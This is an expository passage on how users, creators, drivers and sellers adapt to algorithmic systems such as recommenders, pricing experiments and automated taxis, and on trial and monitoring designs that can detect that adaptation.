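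| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint about likes, compared with no hint | +2.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hint about listening time, compared with no hint | −3.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

People with the hint about likes used the two buttons on 11.7 songs on average, and people with the hint about listening time used them on 6.4. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give 1.8. The first group used the buttons roughly a third more than people who had no hint, so much of the difference between the two groups comes from the second group using them less.

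Participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Someone who hears that the algorithm uses likes could easily take this as a request to like more songs. Cen and colleagues reply that the hint about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who heard it pressed the buttons less. People who expected recommendations also used controls that no instruction had mentioned more often. Each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, so they would have struggled to guess what the researchers were comparing. The researchers also note that the promise of recommendations led people under 35 to skip many more songs within seconds, while older people mostly pressed more buttons. A shared wish to please would not obviously produce that difference, although only the difference in fast skipping was statistically significant.

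These replies explain the effect of promising recommendations more convincingly than the effect of the hints. If people pressed "like" to improve what they were recommended, the hint about likes should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people already believe likes matter most, and so use them more whenever they want good recommendations. People who expected no recommendations may also have wanted the algorithm to get their taste right. Whatever their motive, people used the buttons differently depending on what they had heard about the algorithm, even though everyone's songs came from the same random pool, so likes are an unreliable measure of how much people enjoy a song.

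The promise of recommendations may have made people more attentive in general, but it had a larger effect on those who used music services more than once a week. They pressed the buttons 4.7 more times, compared with 1.5 more for the others. This fits a strategic response, since frequent users would gain most from better recommendations, though they are also more used to pressing the buttons.

After the sessions, the researchers asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others kept several YouTube accounts or looked things up in a private window. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied with a standard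 deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

The experiment can't show how much of this happens on a live platform. Participants had ten minutes with a player that never responded to them, so they could not discover whether their efforts worked or get tired of making them. The group averages also don't show how many people adapted. On live platforms, companies rarely announce which signals count, so users have to infer them from their feeds, developing what *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) and other studies call folk theories. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposing view that users will mostly not behave strategically. This could be consistent with the experiment if many people behave strategically on occasion but few do so all the time.

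A company can misread its own trials if it ignores the possibility that users are acting to shape their recommendations. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more clicks. Users may prefer its recommendations, or they may like them less and be clicking more to correct them.

### Users with minority tastes

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, argue that the burden of managing a feed falls mainly on people with unusual tastes. They surveyed TikTok users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and nearly 60% said they deliberately curated their feeds. Some watched videos they didn't like because they wanted to see more from the same category. Others hid interests, such as religion or hiking, that they preferred to keep off TikTok.

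In Haupt and colleagues' model, a platform first shows a new user every kind of video, then works out which group the user belongs to and recommends that group's favourite kind. In their main example, some videos appeal only to the majority, others appeal mostly to the minority, and most people in both groups enjoy mainstream videos. Majority users can just watch what they like. Haupt and colleagues conclude that minority users will skip every mainstream video, although they would enjoy most of them, and watch every niche video, including those they dislike, because the platform might otherwise mistake them for majority users.

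Either of these distortions can occur in their example, but apparently not both at once. Avoiding mainstream videos helps only if the platform treats a user who has watched nothing as part of the minority, which requires the minority to make up at least about 42% of users. Minority users then only need to skip mainstream videos, and gain nothing by watching niche videos they dislike. If the minority is smaller, the platform identifies its members only when they watch something niche, so they have a reason to exaggerate their interest but not to avoid the mainstream. Most minority tastes are shared by far fewer than 42% of users, so exaggeration is probably the more common problem.

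Haupt and colleagues also prove that, with two groups, people who exaggerate make things worse for others who share their taste. If some fans of a niche watch everything in it, the platform comes to expect this of all the niche's fans and may fail to recognise a fan who watches selectively. The survey answers confirm that some people exaggerate, but they are not evidence that people with minority tastes do it more than others.

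One proposed remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises not to learn from users' views of mainstream videos. Minority users could then watch these videos without affecting their recommendations, but the promise will change their behaviour only if they believe it. A 2023 paper by Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggests letting users choose between algorithms and giving them better ways to send feedback.

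### Creators who adapt to a ranking

Creators have more to gain than viewers from working out how an algorithm works, because it can determine how many people see their work. In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions between friends and family. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in the Wall Street Journal, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn that publishers' most divisive content was going viral, which gave them an incentive to make more of it. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care were not spreading well.

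According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, political parties as well as publishers were asking by early 2019 whether the new ranking encouraged negativity. The researchers it cites found that engagement with party posts shifted in late 2018, but they could not determine the cause without access to the algorithm. Peretti's email is good evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show how far publishers acted on it.

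*CHASE* (2026) used a simulation to isolate how creators respond to a ranker. Simulated creators in six subject areas revised their documents over 20 rounds to rank higher with a large language model, which was not changed or retrained. Over those rounds, the features that raised a document's rank became a worse guide to its quality, which the researchers had assessed separately. Control runs helped to separate this effect from that of rewriting in general. The results fit Goodhart's law, but the effects varied considerably between subject areas. Real creators also have regular readers who may leave if quality falls.

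Creators study how platforms rank their work. *Learning the algorithm* (Urban, 2026) analysed 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm. Many presented visibility as something creators could achieve by watching their metrics and adjusting their strategy. The videos are evidence of what creators believe, but not of whether their adjustments work.

Field data on recent ranking changes show more about audiences than about creators. Tubefilter (2026) reports on the media company Little Dot's analysis of a January 2025 YouTube update. The average length of the videos YouTube suggested fell from 80 minutes to 40. Within three months, viewing of "ultra-long-form" videos had dropped by more than 90% from its 2024 average. Creators of these videos had an obvious reason to make shorter ones, but the figures measure viewing, not uploads, so they don't show whether creators did.

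Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. After Facebook began to show less news and politics, average reactions to the news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts by 21 non-news pages, such as shops and sports leagues, rose by 78%. The news organisations still posted slightly more than before.

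News outlets have little reason to stop posting on a platform that hides their work, because linking to a story they have already written for their own site takes little extra work. Talaga and colleagues counted posts, which would not show whether outlets had changed their headlines or subjects to win back attention. Reactions began to recover around the 2024 election, and Facebook ended the policy in January 2025. Low-quality outlets gained most from the reversal. The data end only weeks after the policy did, too soon to tell whether publishers responded by producing more low-quality news.

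### Groups that coordinate

A single user has almost no influence on what a platform recommends to others, but a group can have a good deal if its members coordinate, as the drivers at Reagan National did when they logged off together. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) study fans who want to promote a little-known artist. The fans agree to add one of the artist's songs at chosen points in playlists they already control. A recommender trained on those playlists learns to associate the song with the songs around it and suggests it to other listeners.

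Researchers tested a fan campaign to promote a song on a model that a major streaming platform had released publicly. The song gained far more recommendations than any other song. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, and the fans' own recommendations remained as relevant as before. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore be unlikely to notice the campaign, and would have little reason to stop it if it did.

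Success would be harder if other fans did the same. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tests two groups with different aims trying to influence the same system. In the recommender experiments, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were. If every artist's fans organised, the largest fan bases would probably win, and little-known artists would lose the advantage of going first.

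Some people use the same method on behalf of strangers. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes campaigns urging users to engage with creators believed to be suppressed by an algorithm. This can work because many recommenders infer one person's taste from the behaviour of others with similar histories, so one user's click can put a post in another user's feed, even if the algorithm was not suppressing anyone. The recommender also records the click as a sign of the clicker's own interest, even if they don't care for the post.

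### Strategy or a change of taste

Someone who starts watching more celebrity videos may be trying to shape their feed, may have developed a taste for celebrities, or may have liked them all along without the recommendations reflecting it. Viewing records alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

Theorists have modelled real changes in users' tastes as well as strategic behaviour. In Agarwal and Brown's *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, a user's choices depend on what they have already consumed on the platform. In a simulation by Facebook (2021), a recommender amplified users' preferences most clearly when it nearly always chose items they were very likely to prefer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for a platform changing people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy or predict.

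The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In spring 2022, the Chinese platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The boosted group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign.

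Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed these users celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that they would watch them, and its recommendations stayed the same. A model in that position is performatively stable, since its own data contain no evidence that a better model exists. The reminders produced new evidence when users responded to the celebrities. The algorithm learned from these responses and kept recommending similar videos after the boost ended.

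The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the 14.75% is an average over the whole boosted group, the people who received a reminder because of the boost must have increased their late-night use by much more than that, after one boosted showing of a clip that usually lasted under 30 seconds.

The reminders could also have created an interest in celebrities instead of revealing one. The researchers examined how often users played the videos the feed recommended, but after the campaign the two groups had different feeds. A cleaner test would show both groups the same randomly chosen celebrity videos some weeks later. The boosted group should watch more of these videos if the reminders changed people's tastes, and about as much as the other group if only the algorithm had learned something.

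To test whether users are acting strategically, a platform could offer some of them a private session and assure them that nothing they do in it will affect their recommendations. Users who have been skipping pop songs to keep them out of their feed should immediately start finishing some, while those whose taste has changed should keep skipping. The test resembles the choice of incentive in the music-player experiment and has the same weakness, because people may not believe the assurance or may keep skipping out of habit.

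Researchers can also measure people's views outside the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a separate experiment on 1,256 US users of X, in which reordering posts affected hostility between political camps. Users might click on a post to influence their feed, but they have no such reason to misreport their opinions to a researcher, so these results are better evidence than clicks that a ranking can change people. However, political opinions are not the same as tastes in content.

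According to Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, X's algorithm seems to have affected which issues people thought important and how they interpreted events, but not which party they identified with. It also changed the networks through which they got information. That complicates any test that turns an algorithm off to see whether its effects last. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms turned the algorithm off and found no political effects, but a user who returns to a chronological feed may still follow accounts they found through the algorithm.

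## Field trials that can reveal adaptation

When a company tests a new controller on a random sample of its users, the trial can give an inaccurate estimate of what will happen when everyone has the controller, even if the sample is large enough to measure the effect on those users precisely.

Suppose 120 people an hour ask for a ride in a district where drivers can provide 100. The ride-hailing company offers a discount to a random half of them. Requests from that half rise from 60 to 80, while the other half still makes 60. Drivers take requests as they come, so the half with the discount gets 57 rides and the other half gets 43. The discount appears to raise ridership by a third. If the company gave it to everyone, 160 people would ask for a ride but drivers could still provide only 100, so ridership would not change. Repeating the trial in a thousand districts would make the estimate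 more precise but would not remove this bias.

The company needs to know the global treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between using the new setting across the whole system and using the old one (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024, *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*). Interference is only one reason a random sample can miss it. A two-week trial ends before people have learned much, however many of them take part. And if only 1% of drivers have a new pay rule, they are unlikely to find one another and log off together, as the drivers at Reagan National did.

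### Buyers who wait for the discount

A switchback experiment switches a whole system between two or more settings over time. DiDi, for example, alternated between versions of its matching controller every half hour. This keeps treated and untreated riders from competing for the same drivers. But people can respond to the switching itself. For example, a shopper who sees the higher of two prices could come back another day.

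In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues work out how far this can mislead a seller. Each day, a shop charges its usual price p or, with probability q, a price s dollars lower. Buyers know the pattern, perhaps from a website that tracks prices. Each wants one item, which is worth v dollars to them. They value a gain of one dollar tomorrow at g dollars today, where g is their patience, between 0 and 1.

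A buyer who sees the discount has nothing to wait for. A buyer who sees the full price can gain v − p now, or v − p + s on the first discount day. That day comes t days later with probability (1 − q)ᵗ⁻¹q, and waiting t days multiplies the value of the gain by gᵗ. Adding up all the possible waits gives

value of waiting = (v − p + s) × gq / (1 − g + gq)

The buyer pays the full price only if v − p is at least this large, which simplifies to

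v ≥ p + s × gq / (1 − g)

With g = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the last fraction is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Offering a $1 discount on half of all days therefore reduces sales on the other days as much as a $2 price rise would.

Suppose 100 people visit the shop each day and, when the price is constant, each dollar of it deters five of them from buying. The usual price is $8 and the discounted price is $7.

| | Daily sales at $8 | Daily sales at $7 | Apparent effect of $1 |
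|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Switchback, counting only that day's visitors | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Switchback, counting all sales | 50 | 80 | 30 |

In the second row, the estimated price response is three times the true value, because the shop compared people willing to pay $10 with people willing to pay $7 but treats the two groups as differing by $1. In general, waiting multiplies the estimate by 1 + gq/(1 − g). If the shop can't separate new visitors from returning ones, the factor is 1/q + g/(1 − g), which is 6 here. Even if buyers had no patience, that estimate would be twice the true value, because people who can't afford $8 return when the price is $7.

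An error of this size can reverse a decision. At a constant price, the shop would take $480 a day at $8 and only $455 at $7. But when the price varies from day to day, it takes $400 from each full-price day's visitors and $455 from each discount day's, so it seems that the discount should be permanent.

If the shop knew how patient its buyers were, it could divide its estimate by three. But it would see the same sales of 50 and 65 if its buyers never waited and each extra dollar deterred 15 of them, in which case a permanent price cut would be right. Wu and colleagues prove that no analysis of a two-price trial can distinguish such cases, however long the trial runs. Sales from before the trial would help, since the patient buyers bought 60 items a day at a constant $8, but only if demand has not changed for some other reason.

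Adding a third price solves this. Suppose the shop charges $8 on half of all days, $7 on a quarter and $6 on a quarter. Buyers who see $7 can wait only for $6, while buyers who see $8 can wait for either discount, so waiting distorts sales more at $8. With the same patience, people now buy at $8 only if the item is worth at least $11 to them, at $7 if it is worth at least $8, and at $6 if it is worth at least $6. The shop sells 45 items to a day's visitors at $8, 60 at $7 and 70 at $6. Cutting the price from $8 to $7 adds 15 sales, and cutting it from $7 to $6 adds 10. Doubling the smaller difference and subtracting the larger gives 5, the true response to a $1 cut.

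This works because waiting multiplies the lower step by 1 + gq/(1 − g) and the upper step by 1 + 2gq/(1 − g), where q is now the probability of each discount. The shop doesn't need to know g, and the correction still works if some buyers are more patient than others. Wu and colleagues also give a version for shops that can't tell when a buyer first arrived.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. If daily sales vary equally at all prices and the shop divides its days equally among them, the corrected estimate based on each day's visitors has about ten times the variance of a simple two-price comparison of the same length. Wu and colleagues simulated 500 days of sales and compared mean squared errors, which combine bias and noise. For a product modelled on Diet Coke, with g = 0.8 and price steps of 82 cents, the error was 0.055 with two prices and 0.015 with three, using the version of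 the correction based on all sales. With g = 0.5 and steps of 80 cents, the error was 0.009 with two prices and 0.012 with three. The correction is exact only for very small discounts or, as in the example above, when demand falls in a straight line as price rises. In the Diet Coke simulations with g = 0.8, the corrected estimates still overstated the price response by roughly 30% to 70%.

The correction also assumes that buyers understand the pattern of prices from the start. If they work it out during the trial, the distortion will grow from week to week and the correction may no longer remove it. Leaving price changes unannounced, as in the Minnesota toll trials, can delay this learning but not prevent it. A switchback with daily changes also can't measure habits that take months to form, because no price lasts long enough.

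### Rivals who run trials at the same time

Other sellers can distort a price trial too. Suppose two shops with no costs each sell 60 − 5p + 3r items a day, where p is the shop's own price and r is its rival's. If both try out higher prices on the same days and neither can see the other's price, each will find that a $1 rise loses it only two sales, because its rival's $1 rise offsets three of the five sales it would have lost. If each shop then sets the price that would maximize its profit according to its estimate, both will charge $15, the same price they would choose if they colluded. If they had picked their trial days independently, each would have found the true loss of five sales, and prices would have settled at about $8.57.

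*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) proves that this can happen in a broad class of markets. Light and Wang argue that sellers' trials can coincide without any agreement, for instance because many sellers use pricing software that updates on a common schedule. Depending on which sellers can see whose prices, the same bias can also push prices below the competitive level. The bias disappears if every seller independently chooses its trial days at random, but a seller can't make its rivals do this.

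A company that runs a whole market can use small random price changes to correct for interference. Wu and colleagues cite Wager and Xu (2021) and Munro and colleagues (2025) for this method. A ride-hailing company, for example, could randomly vary each driver's pay by a few cents, too little to disturb the market, and measure how the driver's hours change. It could then use a model of the market to calculate what would happen if everyone's pay changed. This is cheaper and less disruptive than switching a whole city, but the result depends on the market model and holds only for pay close to current levels. Drivers would hardly notice a few cents, so the trial could not show what they would learn or how they would organise in response to a large change.

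### Separating what people have learned from everything else

Google's search advertising group wanted to know whether people learned from some adverts to ignore adverts in general. Running an ordinary test for several months did not answer the question. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) that the immediate effect of an advertising change varied with the season and with other updates to the system. Those variations could easily be larger than the slow effect the group was looking for.

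Their first solution was to end each test by returning both groups to the same system. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen during the test. But the team learned nothing about the slow effect until the test was over.

They therefore added another group. Each day, they picked a new set of users at random from a large pool that almost always saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. The table gives made-up results for the 90th day of a test that shows people more adverts.

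| Version on day 90 | Version on earlier days | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 |
| New | Old | 120 |
| New | New | 105 |

The new version immediately adds 20 clicks, but people who have used it for three months make 15 fewer clicks than people seeing it for the first time. The lasting gain is 5 clicks, a quarter of what a one-day test would suggest. Season and software can't explain the 15-click difference, because both groups see the same version on the same day.

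Google's tests usually lasted about three months. In ten of them, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, slowing at about the same rate each time. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

The team identified people by browser cookies, which many people delete, so those it could follow for three months may have been unusual. The researchers checked for this and found that the quality of the adverts predicted how people's behaviour changed, which cookie deletion would not easily explain. They also acknowledge that a test on users doesn't capture how advertisers respond. The comparison would have another flaw on a personalised feed, because the algorithm would also have learned about the long-exposed users and would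 show them different posts than it showed the newcomers.

Returning to the old system works best for detecting habits. People who were acting strategically may switch back as soon as they recognise the old version, so the test would miss their response. The shop whose customers learned to stay away when it charged $40 could have used a reversal to estimate c, the number of buyers lost for each extra dollar. If it went back to $20 after customers had fully adjusted, it would sell 40 units in the first week, compared with 60 before the price rise. A shortfall of 20 units after a $20 rise means that c = 1. If the shop had charged $40 for only three months, with customers making half of their remaining adjustment each month, the shortfall would be 17.5 units and the estimate of c would be 0.875. The shop would still need to compare its sales with those in a similar town where the price had stayed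 at $20, in case something else, such as a factory closing, had reduced demand.

The month-long driving studies followed people from their first exposure, which shows how behaviour changes with practice, but over the same weeks the weather changes and drivers get used to the car. Randomised start dates can separate practice from the weather. If a third of the participants get a driver-assistance system in January, a third in March and a third in May, researchers can compare people with five months, three months and one month of practice on the same June day. The trial takes longer, and the last group has to wait for any benefit. Participants who hear about the system from friends will already know some of what those friends have learned, so the comparison will understate the effect of learning. The comparison also becomes hard to interpret if the manufacturer updates the software, because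 the January group will have learned on an older version.

### Whole towns, larger shares and long-term holdouts

If a company gives a controller to everyone in some towns and no one in others, people in the towns that have it can compete, copy one another and organise as they would after a full launch. A marketplace can do something similar with groups of competing products. Wu and colleagues cite a pricing experiment on Airbnb in which Holtz and colleagues (2025) randomised clusters of listings to reduce interference.

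Town trials are less precise because a company has far fewer towns than users. Suppose crash rates in similar towns typically change by 20% from year to year for local reasons. A comparison of five towns with five others then has a standard error of about 13%, so it could easily miss a 20% rise. Adding more users in each town would not help. Town trials also miss effects that spread across town borders, such as through commuters or national news.

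Varying the share of people who have the controller shows how the response depends on that share. In the earlier example of a navigation app, the side road was much faster when a tenth of drivers took it and slower than the main road when all of them did. A company that tried several shares in between would see the side road's advantage shrink before every driver had the app. But if it raised the share step by step in one town, it could not separate the effect of the share from other changes over time, so it would need several towns at each share. It could also miss a response that appears only above the highest share it tried, such as drivers coordinating once nearly all of them have the same pay rule.

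A long-term holdout group keeps the old system after everyone else has switched to the new one. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and keep some users out of all of them to measure the combined long-term effect. Collis used Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year study of adverts, far longer than most companies would run a trial for its own sake. But a holdout group can't show which of the many changes mattered. The company must also maintain the old system, and the people in the group go without any improvements. The new system still affects them indirectly. A viewer with the old video ranking still watches videos whose makers have adapted to the new one, so effects that reach both groups cancel out in the comparison.

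### Paying people to change what a model measures

All of these designs detect adaptation only after people have responded to a controller. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, instead measured in advance how easily people could change each of a model's inputs, then fitted the model to account for this. Their example was lending apps in Kenya, which score applicants on how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them weekly rewards.

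In the first phase, the app offered people randomly chosen amounts to change a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers used these responses to estimate a cost for each behaviour, where their model sets the change in a behaviour equal to the reward for it divided by its cost.

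They then fitted rules that paid people according to predictions of their income and other characteristics. People with high incomes sent fewer texts, so a standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated cost for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts that an average person facing this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. Their "strategy-robust" rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which would reduce texts by about three a week.

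In the last phase, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the rule and a calculator for their reward. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so changes in phone use would usually make the predictions worse. Predictions of income could still improve if, for example, high earners found it easier than others to change their behaviour. The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the characteristics.

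| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant. The researchers' model predicted the error of the disclosed robust rule well, at $4.02, but greatly overestimated that of the disclosed standard rule, at $7.78. It was therefore better at ranking the rules than at predicting how much people's responses would increase the error.

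People who had not seen a rule mostly guessed wrong, and about 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that lowered their reward. Among people who had seen the rule, about 75% went in the direction that raised it. A company that tested a secret rule could therefore conclude that nobody can game it, but this would hold only until the rule became public. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight warn in an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), that a rule shown to some users can leak to the whole market, so a trial of disclosure may be impossible to undo. Their method avoids this problem because a company can measure how hard it is for people to change each behaviour without revealing which behaviours its rule uses.

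The method is expensive and covers only behaviours that the researchers think of in advance. Asking people is cheaper but less reliable. When 171 people predicted how Kenyans would respond to the payments, the costs implied by their answers correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. In the 2026 online appendix to the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight adapt the method to systems already in use, whose users may have changed their behaviour before the study began. This version requires the company to vary its rule at random. The Kenyan experiment used weekly challenges and scattered participants, so it could not show what borrowers would work out over a year or teach one another.

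### A trial plan for an automated taxi

Suppose a company runs automated taxis in 12 towns and has trained a new driving policy that leaves a longer gap to the car ahead in heavy traffic. Its simulations predict smoother rides and fewer collisions, but other drivers may learn that the taxis always leave room and cut in more often and more closely. The plan below combines several of the designs above, and its numbers are illustrative.

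| Stage | Length | What the company does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 weeks | Runs the old policy in all 12 towns | How much the towns differ already |
| Safety check | 4 weeks | Runs the new policy in a few taxis, each with a trained driver aboard | Immediate hazards |
| Main trial | 24 weeks | Runs the new policy in all taxis in four towns and a quarter of taxis in four others; the last four are control towns | What drivers learn, and whether it depends on the share of taxis |
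| Reversal | 8 weeks | Returns two of the four full-share towns to the old policy in small steps | Whether new habits persist |
| Holdout | 1 year | Launches elsewhere but keeps the old policy in two control towns | Slower changes |

The company assigns the towns at random. During the main trial, it also borrows Google's idea of fresh users by running the new policy each day on a random 2% of taxis in the control towns. Drivers there meet too few of these taxis to learn anything from them.

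Suppose that by week 24, other cars cut in front of taxis with the old policy in the control towns 20 times per 100 miles. They cut in front of the one-day taxis in the same towns 26 times per 100 miles, and in front of taxis in the towns where every taxi has the new policy 34 times. If the towns were alike in the baseline stage, the longer gap accounts for 6 extra cut-ins and local drivers' learning for another 8. An ordinary trial in which one taxi in 50 had the new policy would have found only the first 6.

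Cut-ins measure adaptation but not necessarily harm, so the main safety measure is the number of near-collisions on the taxis' routes, including those between two other vehicles. Fixed roadside cameras count them, because a taxi's own sensors have only a partial view of other traffic. The company also records the gap at each cut-in, hard braking by the cars behind, pedestrians stepping out, injuries and journey times. If changes in near-collisions typically differ by 10% between towns for local reasons, a trial with four towns in each group would reliably detect only a rise of about 25% or more. Ruling out a 10% rise would require many more towns.

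The company sets the stopping rule before the trial begins and authorizes an independent safety board to enforce it. The board suspends the new policy after any serious injury to which the longer gap may have contributed. It also compares near-collisions every four weeks. If each group of four towns normally has 160 in that period, the board stops the trial when the full-share towns have at least 50 more than the control towns. If near-collisions occur independently, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one in 400 comparisons. A real rise of 30% would have only about a 50% chance of triggering the rule in any one comparison. A board that gave more weight to safety would therefore choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

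The company doesn't end the trial early just because the results are good. If the learned part of the increase in cut-ins is still growing at week 24, the company extends the main trial by another 24 weeks. If it is still growing after that, the company doesn't launch. Whenever the trial ends, taxis should return to shorter gaps gradually, or leave the road for a while if the danger is urgent, because drivers who have learned to expect room may keep pulling in.

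### People who cannot opt out

Participants in the Kenyan experiment gave informed consent and, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, could decide each week whether to accept a new challenge. A taxi passenger can have a similar choice, but a cyclist beside the taxi can't and may gain nothing from the passenger's smoother ride.

Companies change driving software anyway, which is a good reason to prefer a trial to an untested launch in all 12 towns. Such a launch would expose more people, with no control towns to reveal the harm and no rule for stopping. But the company could also keep the old policy, so this argument doesn't justify exposing anyone to the new one. Before the main trial, the company should therefore have evidence that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one for people outside the taxi, assuming that they behave as they do now. This rules out some informative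 experiments, such as making some taxis brake late at random to find out how quickly pedestrians become wary.

Elected councils can agree to a trial on their residents' behalf, and should be able to withdraw. Their consent is weaker than personal consent, because a council may want the taxis for reasons that matter little to the pedestrians who cross in front of them. The company should choose trial towns at random from all those that agree, so that it can't pick the ones least likely to complain.

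If the company told the public that its taxis now leave longer gaps, the trial could not measure whether drivers learn this on their own. The company could instead announce where and when it is testing new driving software, how to report a problem and who can stop the trial. Until the trial is over, it could give the details of the policy only to the council and the safety board. If the board finds that people need to know about the gap to stay safe, the company should tell them at once, even though this would spoil the measurement.

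## Monitoring a controller after deployment

The taxi company's trial would last about two years, but drivers would go on learning after it ended, and each software update would give them something new to learn. To notice this, the company has to keep measuring what people do. It also has to work out whether its controller caused any change it finds.

Many engineers use software that raises an alarm when it detects "concept drift", their term for any change in the data that a model receives. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors can't determine whether the model caused the drift. Engineers need other kinds of data to find that out.

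### Behaviour and time since first exposure

A carmaker could plot how much drivers look away from the road against the number of weeks since they first used lane centering. As in a trial with staggered start dates, the effects of practice would appear about the same number of weeks after first use in drivers who started in January and those who started in April, while the effects of weather would appear in both groups in the same month. The carmaker needs the date of each driver's first use and repeated measurements of the same driver. An average over all its cars isn't enough, because when sales are rising, the growing number of new users can hide how experienced drivers behave.

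An average tracked over time can mislead when people stop using the system. Suppose half of drivers look away 10% of the time and half 20%, and the careful half quit after three months. The average rises from 15% to 20% although nobody has changed. Following only the drivers who stay avoids this mistake, but the result doesn't describe those who left.

A flat curve is also hard to interpret, because people may have adapted within days, as the last group of Volvo drivers perhaps did. Measuring behaviour before first use would help. For people outside the car, such as cyclists, the company can't know when they first encountered one of its taxis, so it would have to use the date the taxis arrived in the neighbourhood.

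### A proxy that improves while the outcome gets worse

In the Tesla study, escalated warnings fell while drivers took their hands off the wheel more. To catch this, a company has to measure the outcome separately from the proxy its system records. It could ask drivers for permission to film them and have people review a random sample of clips. If the share of clips showing a distracted driver rose from 10% to 15% between two months, comparing 1,000 clips from each month would detect the rise about nine times in ten, provided the clips came from different drivers. A ride-hailing company, whose measure of balance improves when riders give up, could count the people who opened the app and never got a car.

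A proxy and an outcome can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the controller. For example, heavy snow could increase crashes in a month when drivers happened to trigger fewer warnings. Taking the same measurements in cars without the system would show whether the snow was responsible.

### Small random changes to the controller

Randomising what the controller does separates its effect from outside drift, because snow and fuel prices affect both versions of the controller alike. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) applies this to predictions by randomly assigning each person one of two predictions and comparing the outcomes. A lender could do this with risk ratings that affect the interest rate. If people given the poor rating default more often, the rating itself must have contributed.

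They also estimate how many people this takes. Let a and b be the probabilities of default under the two ratings. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If the poor rating raises defaults from 10% to 20%, N is 98. If it raises them only to 12%, N is about 1,880, and if only to 11%, about 7,200. A test with groups of these sizes would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which the expected result only just reaches the threshold. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small to detect with the number of people available "regions of indistinguishability".

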